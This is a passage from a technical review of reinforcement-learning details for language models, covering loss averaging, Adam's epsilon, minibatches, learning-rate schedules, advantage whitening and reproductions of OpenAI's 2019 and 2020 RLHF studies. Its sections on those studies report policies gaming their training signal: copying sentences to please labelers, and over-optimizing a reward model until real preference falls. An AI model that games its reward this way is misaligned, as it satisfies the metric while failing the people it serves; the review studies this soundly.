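| Model and training data | Sequence mean, best / end | Token mean, best / end | Balanced, best / end |
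| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Balanced aggregation finished highest in three of the four settings and had the highest peak in two. The largest gap in the table is 3.4 points, smaller than the five-point standard deviation between seeds that Verma measured on other tasks. The drop from peak to end, however, was largest under the token mean in all four settings.

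The paper concludes that the token mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the sequence mean suits Qwen3-1.7B. Six of the eight comparisons between the two rules fit this conclusion. The paper explains the difference by response length. Lengths varied more with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes it harmful to give every response equal weight. With Qwen3-1.7B, lengths varied less, but wrong answers were longer than correct ones by a wider margin, which skews the token mean toward wrong answers.

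This account is plausible, and a developer can measure both quantities before choosing a rule. But results from these two models can't distinguish it from the explanation in *Part I*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and Qwen3-1.7B is an aligned one, so both explanations predict the same result. The length limits also differed, at 2,048 tokens for the first model and 8,192 for the second. A better test would vary the spread of response lengths within one model, or compare base and aligned models with similar response lengths.

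### Results on agents

Agent training also requires deciding what counts as one response. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each attempt at a task into turns and treats every turn as a separate sequence. Under its sequence mean, an attempt with 20 turns has 20 times the weight of an attempt with one. The baseline that the paper calls GRPO uses the token mean, although GRPO's original formula uses the sequence mean.

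They trained four-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, rewarding success at each task and penalizing badly formatted output. The first three rows show the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last two show the percentage of competition problems that the model, which could use tools, solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Task | Token mean | Sequence mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) | 62.4 | 72.6 |
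| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.7 | 51.3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 83.9 | 68.7 |
| AIME | 50.0 | 27.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.8 | 21.6 |

The paper's overall average falls from 46.16 to 39.23 with the sequence mean, but that average mixes percentages with task scores of about 3 to 5, so the separate rows are more informative. The conclusion calls the effect of loss averaging "limited", which is hard to reconcile with a 22-point drop on AIME, though some of the clipping methods in the same study hurt scores even more on other tasks.

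Wang and colleagues point out that response lengths varied most in mathematics, where the sequence mean did worst. This agrees with the explanation in *Balanced Aggregation*. The explanation in *Part I* fits the results less well. The mathematics runs started from a base model, and the token mean won, as that explanation implies it should. The other three tasks started from a fine-tuned model, but the sequence mean won only on ALFWorld. Length variation might also explain the results on WebShop and Sokoban, but the paper doesn't report enough about lengths on each task to tell.

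Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, trained agents to repair software, with a reward of 1 if the final patch passed all the required tests and 0 otherwise. They treated each whole attempt as one sequence. In runs without a penalty for long turns, whether averaging over tokens or over responses worked better changed from seed to seed. They measured success during training, not on held-out tasks, but the reversals still give reason to doubt any comparison that ran each setting only once.

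Their way of normalizing advantages may also have reduced the difference. They whiten advantages over tokens, so that the average over all response tokens is zero. In the batch with a correct response of 10 tokens and a wrong one of 90, with rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward per token is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are +3 and −0.33. The token mean then gives the two responses total weights of +0.3 and −0.3, which is the balance that balanced aggregation is designed to achieve. The sequence mean gives unbalanced weights of +1.5 and −0.17. A finding about averaging therefore depends on how the program normalized its advantages, and a paper's description of the setup is incomplete without both.

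*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent that searches the web to answer questions. A language model judged each answer against a reference. Dr. GRPO brought no clear gain. The study averaged three runs per setting by default, which makes this result more informative than a comparison of one run each, but it could still have missed a small effect.

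The two studies' findings are mostly compatible. Liu, Chen and colleagues found shorter wrong answers at about the same accuracy, while Wan and colleagues looked for higher scores. Both findings are consistent with a change that saves tokens without improving answers. Wan and colleagues also removed the two divisions together, so a benefit from removing one could have canceled harm from removing the other. They don't explain why the divisions matter so little, but they suggest that the optimizer may be involved.

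### What the optimizer can and cannot explain

Most of these projects use Adam or a close relative, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant therefore barely changes the updates. This is why the choice of $L$ matters little, and it is one reason to expect similar results from the token mean and a constant divisor. Ruan and colleagues used Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update to each weight matrix and also removes its overall size.

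Neither optimizer changes the relative weights of the responses within a batch. If the sequence mean gives a short answer half of the total weight and the token mean gives it a tenth, the gradients point in different directions, and rescaling can't align them. The optimizer is therefore unlikely to explain why the two means give different results in one study but not in another, unless it also changes how much noise is acceptable in training. None of the experiments described here varied both the optimizer and the averaging rule.

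The overall size of the loss still matters when the program clips the gradient at a fixed threshold or adds another term to the loss. If responses average 800 tokens and $L$ is 8,192, dividing by $L$ makes the policy's part of the gradient about a tenth as large as the token mean does. A clipping threshold that used to limit many updates may then limit almost none. If the loss also contains a KL penalty that is still averaged over tokens, the penalty becomes about ten times as strong relative to the reward, so both terms should use the same divisor.

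Several results remain unexplained. Length variation explains the large effect in mathematics, but no one has shown that it explains the opposite result on ALFWorld. The starting model explains the results in *Part I*, but it may only be a proxy for response length. The larger late declines under the token mean in *Balanced Aggregation* could come from the extra weight it gives wrong answers. *ARLArena* offers some indirect support for this, since it traced the collapse of two loosely clipped methods to responses with negative advantages that had already become much less likely. But those runs all used the token mean, so they can't show whether another rule would have prevented the collapse. Changing the average also doesn't fix a bad reward, as the collapse of Zhang and colleagues' length-rewarded policy showed.

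The rewards in these comparisons came from checked answers, task success, a judge with reference answers or, in the last comparison, length alone. The arithmetic is the same with a learned reward model, but the direction of the effect depends on whether the low-scoring responses are the longer ones. The size of the effect depends on how much response lengths vary. Among summaries of 25 to 50 tokens, the sequence mean can change a token's relative weight by at most a factor of two. Among reasoning responses of 500 to 20,000 tokens, the factor can reach 40. A developer can check which case applies by logging the average length of responses with positive and negative advantages, and the total weight that the loss gives to each group.

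## Making the update: optimizer, learning-rate schedule, minibatches and normalization

An optimizer uses the gradient of the averaged loss to change the policy's weights. How far the policy moves depends on the optimizer's constants, the number of updates per rollout, the learning rate and the scale of the advantages.

### Where Adam adds its small constant

Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradients and another, $v_t$, of its squared gradients. It moves the weight by the learning rate $\alpha$ times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, so weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. A small constant $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to PPO's clipping range) keeps the denominator away from zero. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ counts the updates and the decay rates $\beta_1$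 and $\beta_2$ are usually 0.9 and 0.999.

PyTorch adds $\varepsilon$ after correcting $v_t$, while TensorFlow, which OpenAI used in 2019, adds it before. Hugging Face's 2023 post rearranges the two formulas so that only one term differs:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon_t}, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \begin{cases}\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t} & \text{PyTorch}\\[2pt] \varepsilon & \text{TensorFlow}\end{cases}$$

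With $\varepsilon$ at 10⁻⁵, TensorFlow's term is always 10⁻⁵, while PyTorch's is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at the first update, 3 × 10⁻⁶ at the hundredth and 8 × 10⁻⁶ at the thousandth. PyTorch's smaller term makes the denominator smaller and the step larger. On the first update, a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ moves by 0.5α in PyTorch but only 0.03α in TensorFlow. A weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves by almost α in both, so the difference matters only where gradients are small.

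To measure the effect, the Hugging Face team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code, then trained on the same data in PyTorch. These are the figures after two epochs:

| | OpenAI's code (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Clipped fraction | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
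| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |

Moving $\varepsilon$ within the PyTorch program brought every figure back close to the original, which is strong evidence that its position caused the gap.

In full runs against a learned reward, the two versions of Adam performed about equally well with GPT-2. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused much bigger spikes in the score and the KL divergence. In one seed, the divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the KL penalty controller's target of 6. The post concludes that the problem affects larger models more, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend.

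A developer who wants to match OpenAI's curves needs the TensorFlow form. Others can keep PyTorch's form but should watch the smallest and largest ratios during the first updates. A lower initial learning rate might also make those updates less extreme, but the post doesn't test this.

### Batches, minibatches and passes

Each rollout produces a batch of responses. The program divides it into minibatches and updates the weights once per minibatch. If a minibatch doesn't fit in memory, gradient accumulation splits it into partial batches, which can introduce averaging errors. One trip through the whole batch is a pass, which many programs call an epoch. The number of updates per rollout is

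$$\text{passes} \times \frac{\text{batch size}}{\text{minibatch size}}$$

The Hugging Face post gives an example with a batch of eight responses, minibatches of four, partial batches of two and four passes over the batch. Each pass goes through four partial batches and makes two updates. The four passes therefore take 16 gradient computations and make eight updates, and each response contributes to four of those updates.

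| | Responses per rollout | Responses per update | Passes | Updates per rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted example | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 512 | 512 | 4 | 4 |
| *DAPO* | 8,192 | 512 | 1 | 16 |

DAPO makes 16 updates per rollout. It samples 16 responses for each of 512 prompts and splits them into minibatches of 512 responses. The configuration is easy to misread as one update per rollout because it lists both the prompt batch and the minibatch as 512.

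The policy generated all 8,192 responses before the first of those updates. By the sixteenth update, it has already changed 15 times. Sixteen equally large updates would move the weights 16 times as far as one update if they all pointed in the same direction, and about $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times as far if their directions were random. As the policy changes, probability ratios drift away from 1 and clipping begins to take effect.

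DAPO's higher upper clipping limit addresses this. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops receiving an upward push at 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can never reach the limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 exceeds 1. Raising the limit to 1.28 gives rare tokens more room. *Part I* tested the change on mathematics with checked answers. It slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy on aligned models, but on base models, where the clipped fraction was only about 0.3%, it barely affected entropy and reduced accuracy. Among aligned models, the four-billion-parameter one improved steadily up to a limit of 1.32, while the eight-billion-parameter one did best at 1.28. *Part I* calls the smaller model's steady improvement a possible "scaling law", but a few learning curves are weak evidence for one.

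Taking extra updates on each batch may not be worthwhile. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on mathematics with checked answers, normally making one update per 64 responses. In pilot runs with three seeds, taking four clipped updates on each batch lowered plain GRPO's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points for the same number of generated tokens. The drop may have come from reusing old responses, or from four updates changing the model more than one does.

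The same ambiguity affects comparisons of minibatch sizes. Halving the minibatch size doubles the number of updates, and each update stays about as large because Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradient. Unless the developer also lowers the learning rate, the experiment tests two changes at once. Hugging Face's post and the 2024 rebuild report settings that have been used for training against a reward model, but neither isolates the effect of the number of minibatches or passes.

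### Learning rate, annealing and warm-up

OpenAI's 2019 code annealed the learning rate to zero while training both the reward model and the policy. Huang and colleagues used a cosine schedule for fine-tuning and reward modeling, and a linear one for PPO. For simplicity, they used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in all three stages instead of searching for the best rate for each. DAPO raises the rate linearly over the first 20 rollouts, or 320 updates, then holds it at 10⁻⁶. None of these projects reports runs that differ only in their schedule.

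*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that a higher learning rate made PPO learn reasoning tasks faster but less steadily, and made entropy fall more quickly.

Singh and colleagues ran a much stronger test, with 24 seeds per setting and the same prompts for each pair of runs. Doubling a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁶ raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 1.9 points (95% interval 0.5 to 3.3) but lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's by about three points. When the doubled rate instead fell linearly to zero over the run, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept its faster early progress and avoided the drop in accuracy.

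Annealing therefore made a high starting rate safe, but its benefit over a well-chosen constant rate was much smaller. A rate that falls from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to zero averages 10⁻⁶, so the two schedules allow about the same total movement. A method that selects prompts of suitable difficulty beat the constant-rate baseline by about 0.8 points across 60 seeds, and it beat the annealed run by 0.5 points. The implied gain from annealing is roughly 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

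There is less evidence for warm-up. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of web agents, adds warm-up and cosine annealing together, so its comparison can't separate their effects. No study appears to test either one alone for training against a reward model.

### Replacing Adam

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) just multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. It usually trains language models poorly, but Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found that it worked about as well as AdamW, a common version of Adam, when the reward came from checked answers. They also tested each of Adam's two ingredients separately: momentum (the running average of gradients) and the division by $\sqrt{v_t}$, which on its own gives an optimizer called RMSProp. These are average scores on six mathematics and science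 benchmarks after GRPO training:

| Model and length limit at testing | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

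Solving one more problem on either AIME test raises an average by more than half a point, so most of these gaps amount to a handful of problems. Momentum's large deficit in the first row mostly disappears when the same model has 8K tokens to finish its answers. SGD also roughly matched AdamW with PPO and in a 500-step run, and it saved 15.7 GB of memory with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. SGD needs a much larger learning rate than AdamW, so switching optimizers requires retuning.

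Mukherjee and colleagues also support their case with two measurements, which are less convincing than the scores. First, $\sqrt{v_t}$ varied 22 times less across weights than in supervised fine-tuning, which they take to mean that Adam's scaling has little effect. But that scaling depends on relative differences between weights. If every gradient were 22 times smaller, the spread would shrink by the same factor, and Adam would scale each weight's update as before. Second, each new gradient was almost unrelated to the running average, with a cosine similarity of −0.007. They attribute this to the training problem changing along with the policy. Very noisy gradients would give the same result, and averaging is a sensible way to handle noise.

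The measurements suggest another reason to record $\varepsilon$. The standard deviation of $\sqrt{v_t}$ across weights was 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. If typical values are about that small, an $\varepsilon$ of 10⁻⁵ dominates the denominator of Adam's update, and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. It decomposes the running average of a matrix's gradients into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction of change. It then replaces the average with approximately $UV^\top$, which makes all the strengths equal.

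In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on ALFWorld's household tasks, with task success as the reward. They tested three ways of computing advantages, using five seeds for each. With a half-billion-parameter model, Muon at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised success late in training by 11 to 24 percentage points over AdamW at 10⁻⁶, although the interval for the gain under ordinary GRPO included zero.

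Much of this advantage seems to come from larger steps. Muon's updates to the weight matrices were 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. In one comparison, a version of Muon with updates slightly smaller than AdamW's succeeded on 25.5% of tasks, against 38.4% for AdamW and 65.6% for standard Muon. That version also changed the relative step sizes of different layers, so overall step size may not explain the whole difference.

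Raising AdamW's learning rate is not always safe. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, its results with one way of computing advantages were good but inconsistent, and at 5 × 10⁻⁶ its success rate fell almost to zero. But with a three-billion-parameter model, AdamW at 3 × 10⁻⁶ performed about as well as Muon over the whole run. These results suggest that Muon tolerated large steps better than AdamW in these setups, and that tuning AdamW can remove most of the difference.

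An October 2026 paper by Ruan and colleagues, *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, makes a broader claim on weaker evidence. In software-repair tests on two small models, the full recipe reached higher training success than a simpler method with either Adam or Muon. But the recipe also changes the advantage normalization, clipping and penalties. The plots show the longest available run for each setup, except for one that the team selected separately. The results support the combination, but they can't establish that long tasks need Muon.

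### Starting values and random seeds

The reward model's new output layer starts with random weights, so its first scores have an arbitrary scale. OpenAI's 2019 code therefore rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before training the reward model, and again afterward, because training changes the scale.

The same code sets the value model's output weights to zero, so its first predictions are all zero. Huang and colleagues instead copy the value model from the trained reward model. They cite earlier work for the claim that this improves the first updates and reduces drift, but they don't compare the two starting points themselves.

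The copied model's first predictions can be poor. For the summary that ends "leave me alone?", the reward model gave −4.63 after "leave", while the final score was 0.65. As a prediction of that score, −4.63 is off by 5.28, whereas zero would be off by 0.65. The copy may still learn faster because its inner layers already represent something about the quality of a summary, so it isn't obvious from this example whether copying is the better choice.

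Programs that generate on several GPUs also need a different random seed on each. If two processes have the same seed and the same prompt, they can write the same response, and the batch then contains less information than its size suggests. A GRPO group made of copies provides no learning signal. OpenAI's code adds 100,003 times the process number to the run's seed. The large spacing helps keep runs independent when people compare them. If the code added just the process number, the second process of a run with seed 1 would have the same seed as the first process of a run with seed 2. No isolated test has measured the effect of seeding, but a developer can check the seeding by giving every process the same prompt and confirming that the responses differ.

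### Whitening rewards and advantages

OpenAI's 2019 code whitens twice in each minibatch. It first rescales the per-token rewards, which include the KL penalty, and later whitens the advantages calculated from them. For the rewards only, the code adds the original mean back:

$$r' = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

Whitening changes how response length affects the total reward. Suppose every response in a minibatch has 32 tokens, with a reward of 2 on the last token and 0 on the others. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.348. After whitening, the last token has a reward of 5.63 and every other token has −0.117. The total is still 2, but a response with the same score and ten more tokens would now have a total reward 1.17 lower. Lowering the reward model's original score by 0.4 would have the same effect. If the average reward were negative, the same formula would favor longer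 responses.

Huang and colleagues ran PPO with and without reward whitening at several model sizes. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and the judge, GPT-3.5, chose them over human-written summaries less often. But GPT-3.5 also tended to favor longer summaries from every model. At similar summary lengths, the models performed about equally well with and without whitening. The lower win rate therefore seems to be due more to the summaries being shorter than to their being worse at a given length. These results don't show whether longer summaries were really better or GPT-3.5 was just biased toward length.

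Adding the mean back could explain why whitening the rewards shortened the summaries, though nobody has tested this. Rescaling the rewards alone would have little direct effect on the policy, because whitening the advantages later cancels it. Scale could still matter through the value model, whose predictions have to grow with the rewards while the value clipping range stays at 0.2. An experiment that whitened the rewards without adding the mean back could help separate these explanations.

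Huang and colleagues also whiten advantages but report no run without this step. Whitening shifts the advantages as well as rescaling them, so even when every response in a minibatch did better than expected, the tokens with the lowest advantages get negative values and the update discourages them.

### When rewards are nearly equal

GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses. *Part I* examines whether the mean and standard deviation should come from the group or the whole batch, and whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Its evidence comes from math problems whose answers can be checked.

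Dividing by the standard deviation has the largest effect when rewards are nearly equal. If all but ten responses are correct in a batch of 1,024, the size used in *Part I*, the standard deviation is about 0.098 and each wrong response has an advantage of −10.1. If half the responses were correct, each wrong response would have an advantage of −1. Subtracting the mean without dividing would give the wrong responses in the first batch an advantage of −0.99.

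On easy problems, the policy soon answered almost everything correctly, and the standard deviation of the rewards fell quickly. Removing the division by this standard deviation made training more stable and improved accuracy. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied, and performance was about the same with or without the division. *Part I* concludes that dividing by a small standard deviation makes the gradients too large.

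This explanation fits the results, but Adam complicates it. Dividing by a batch-wide value scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor, and Adam largely cancels a steady change in gradient size. Without the division, gradients shrink as the policy makes fewer mistakes, while Adam still divides them by an average that includes the larger earlier gradients. The steps then become smaller, as they would with an annealed learning rate. If these runs used Adam, some of the benefit may have come from these smaller steps.

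Dividing by each group's standard deviation changes the balance between prompts, which Adam can't cancel. If one prompt has seven correct responses out of eight and another has four, the absolute values of the first prompt's advantages add up to 44% of the second's when the program only subtracts the mean, and 66% when it also divides by the standard deviation. The division therefore shifts weight toward prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

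*Part I* then normalized rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. With base models of four and eight billion parameters, this did better on both easy and hard problems than using the group's mean and standard deviation. The paper attributes the improvement to smaller gradients. The different balance between prompts could also be responsible, since dividing by the same number across the batch doesn't change the prompts' relative weights after mean subtraction. Comparing this combination with mean subtraction alone would help separate the two explanations.

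When scores come from a reward model, dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify noise in them. Many programs add a constant to the divisor, as Singh and colleagues do in their GRPO formula, but a very small constant only prevents division by zero. For a group with scores of 0.40, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.42, a constant of 10⁻⁶ leaves the largest advantage at 1.41, while a constant of 0.1 reduces it to 0.09.

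## Checking the code against OpenAI's early results

Tests of the padding, the log-probabilities or the optimizer each check one part of a training program. A developer can check whether the parts work together by trying to reproduce a published result. OpenAI's first two RLHF studies are good targets because their responses are short, so training takes comparatively little compute, and because OpenAI released code and data for both. The 2019 release includes the training code, while the 2020 release includes trained models and the code to run them, but not the code to train them.

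### The 2019 study

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book with text that was either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In the other two, it summarized Reddit posts or news articles. Hired labelers chose the best of four responses to each prompt.

The style tasks needed few labels. After training on 5,000 choices, the model's continuations beat those of the original GPT-2 in 88% of comparisons for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure covers 1,024 passages, with three labelers voting on each. Quadrupling the number of labels made no clear difference. The researchers left error bars off their plot because they had no estimate of the randomness between training runs, which they took to be the largest source of variance.

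For summarization, OpenAI collected 60,000 labeler choices, many of them during training so that it could update the reward model as the policy changed. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. The first three sentences of a Reddit post beat the model's summary in 55% of comparisons.

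OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), explains that the company had asked labelers only to ensure accuracy, so they preferred copied sentences and the model learned to copy. Copied sentences are usually true and quick to check. On Reddit posts, a labeler and a researcher picked the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random picks. The 96% win rate therefore shows that the training satisfied the labelers, but not that the summaries were good.

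### The 2020 study

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to fix this mismatch. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labelers and stayed in close contact with them. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of two-way comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). To limit the effect of length, the team kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens.

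People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than the smaller one, but its summaries were long, and adjusting for length lowered its preference rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that as they weakened the KL penalty, allowing the policy to optimize further against the reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Eventually, higher predicted preference corresponded to lower actual preference.

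The notes released with OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) explain how to generate summaries with the finished policy and score them with the reward model. A replicator can check those two steps directly, but has to reconstruct the training from the paper and whatever details the code contains. Reinforcement learning on the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

### Matching the 2019 code

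In 2023 the Hugging Face team reproduced the two style tasks and ran OpenAI's program for comparison. The old program was hard to run. It was written for TensorFlow 1, which did not work on the newer A100 GPUs. It also had no gradient accumulation, so a batch would not fit on a single V100, or even on eight 16 GB V100s. The remaining option was a machine with eight 32 GB V100s, which only Amazon rented out, at $31 an hour.

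Some of OpenAI's data was lost or corrupted, so the team substituted a public copy of the same kind of book text. According to the project's code repository, *lm-human-preference-details*, the rewrite used the same data, hyperparameters and starting weights as the original program. Differences between the two sets of curves should therefore come from the code or from chance, although neither set will necessarily match OpenAI's 2019 results.

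Before comparing full runs, the team trained the rewrite on data saved from OpenAI's program. This test exposed the difference between the two versions of Adam. After fixing it, the team ran both tasks with ten seeds each and compared 17 quantities, including the score, KL divergence, entropy, value loss and clipped fraction. The post describes the learning curves as nearly identical.

This is strong evidence that the rewrite does what the released code does, but weaker evidence about the 2019 paper. The replication used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the only size described as tested in the notes to OpenAI's released code, *lm-human-preferences*. The released labels came from runs with the 774-million-parameter model, so the reward model was trained on text from the larger model but scored text from the smaller one. The paper also reports a target KL divergence of 10 for sentiment and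 6 for descriptiveness, while the replication used 6 for both. Nobody asked people to compare the new continuations, so the replication did not test the paper's 86% and 88% win rates.

### The summarization run that failed

The Hugging Face team also tried the 2019 summarization task and gave up on it. A run took almost four days, cost close to $3,000, and used only about 30% of the GPUs' capacity. The reward rose, but the summaries were poor, and the copying that Ziegler and colleagues had reported did not appear. The team concluded that the policy had overfitted "somehow" and called the training brittle.

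The failed run probably used OpenAI's code, so the fault may not be in the rewrite. The post links to a log stored with the team's runs of OpenAI's code, and the complaint about Amazon's machine makes sense only for that code.

Even an exact reimplementation of that code might not have produced a model that copies. The strongest copying came from a policy six times as large, with labels collected during training, and the released code supports only labels collected beforehand. On Reddit summaries in 2019, labelers preferred a policy trained with labels collected during training to one trained on the same number collected in advance, by 64% to 36% in the paper's results table (its introduction gives 71%). The second policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The failed run suggests that the task is hard to reproduce from the release, but it does not refute the original finding.

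### Rebuilding the 2020 summarization system

The next attempt successfully reproduced the 2020 study's work on Reddit summarization. Weights & Biases' tutorial *Implementing RLHF* had already rebuilt the task with the trlX library. Huang and colleagues aimed to reproduce how results improve with model size. They trained open language models from the Pythia family with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds for each size.

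They kept many of OpenAI's settings, including a million responses, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and four passes over each batch. Other settings differed, in some cases by a lot:

| | OpenAI, 1.3B model | OpenAI, 6.7B model | Rebuild, all sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate, fine-tuning | 6.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.83 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning rate, reward model | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
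| Learning rate, PPO | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| PPO batch size | 512 | 256 | 512 |
| Posts available for PPO | about 273,000 | about 273,000 | 116,722 |

OpenAI searched over at least seven learning rates for fine-tuning and again for the reward model, then kept the best reward model from three to ten seeds. The rebuild used one learning rate throughout and reported failures as well as successes, which makes it easier for others to repeat.

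The difference in posts came from a guess by Huang and colleagues. A million responses would need far more prompts than the 116,722 posts used for fine-tuning, so they inferred that OpenAI had cycled through those posts between eight and nine times. But an appendix to the 2020 paper describes a larger set for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs no human-written summaries, so this set could include posts whose summaries were too short or too long. OpenAI would have gone through the larger set fewer than four times.

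The comparison data may also differ. OpenAI reports 64,832 comparisons in its release, while the training split of the version that Huang and colleagues used has 92,858.

GPT-3.5 compared each model's summaries with the human-written summaries of the same posts, in random order, and chose the better one in each pair. The results improved with model size, as in OpenAI's original work. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model by the same measure. PPO models did better than models with only supervised fine-tuning at every summary length, so length alone can't explain the gain.

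These results don't show that the rebuild's training was better than OpenAI's. Both winning models are more than twice the size of the OpenAI model they beat, and they started from different pretraining. The 80% also isn't comparable to OpenAI's 61%, because the 80% comes from GPT-3.5's judgments and the 61% from people's, and the 80% is for the best model rather than the average one.

The smallest models were less reliable. The two one-billion-parameter runs that ended up producing text without spaces won less than 20% of comparisons and had drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar decline, but they produced it by varying the KL penalty. In the rebuild it happened at the standard setting, so a developer who ran a single seed at this size could have concluded either that the code worked or that it was broken, depending on the seed.

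The one-billion-parameter reward model also had an odd relationship with the judge:

| Reward model | Agreement with human choices | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 37% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The smallest model agreed with the human labelers more than half the time, but with GPT-3.5 less than half the time. If both columns cover the same comparisons, the first row implies that GPT-3.5 and the labelers agreed on at most about 75% of them. Huang and colleagues interpret the row as a sign that the small model had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. If so, the low win rates at this size could partly reflect the choice of judge, although any reasonable judge would be unlikely to favor summaries without spaces.

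### Curves, trends and human judgments

A developer can claim to have reproduced an RLHF result after matching a learning curve, a trend across model sizes, or people's judgments of the output. Each kind of match needs different evidence, and a developer can achieve one without the others.

| | 2023 replication | 2024 rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning curve | Matched on two style tasks, with one model size | No original curves to match step by step |
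| Trend across model sizes | Not a goal | Matched at three sizes, with GPT-3.5 as judge |
| Human judgments | Not tested | Not tested |

Matching learning curves show that two programs compute nearly the same thing, but not that either is correct, because a faithful copy of a flawed program will match too. Reproducing a trend across model sizes is a looser test. The trend can hold even with a different model family, different data and some bugs, so this test is more useful for judging whether the method works in general but less useful for finding errors.

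Human judgments come closest to measuring what RLHF is meant to achieve, but they are the most expensive results to reproduce, and they depend on who the judges are. A new team could copy the 2019 program exactly, hire more careful labelers and get a far lower win rate for the copying model. The 2024 rebuild used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of people. Its preferences were similar enough to people's to show the expected trend, but the study did not test whether people would have preferred the 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries 80% of the time or 65%.

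### Why success does not make every detail necessary

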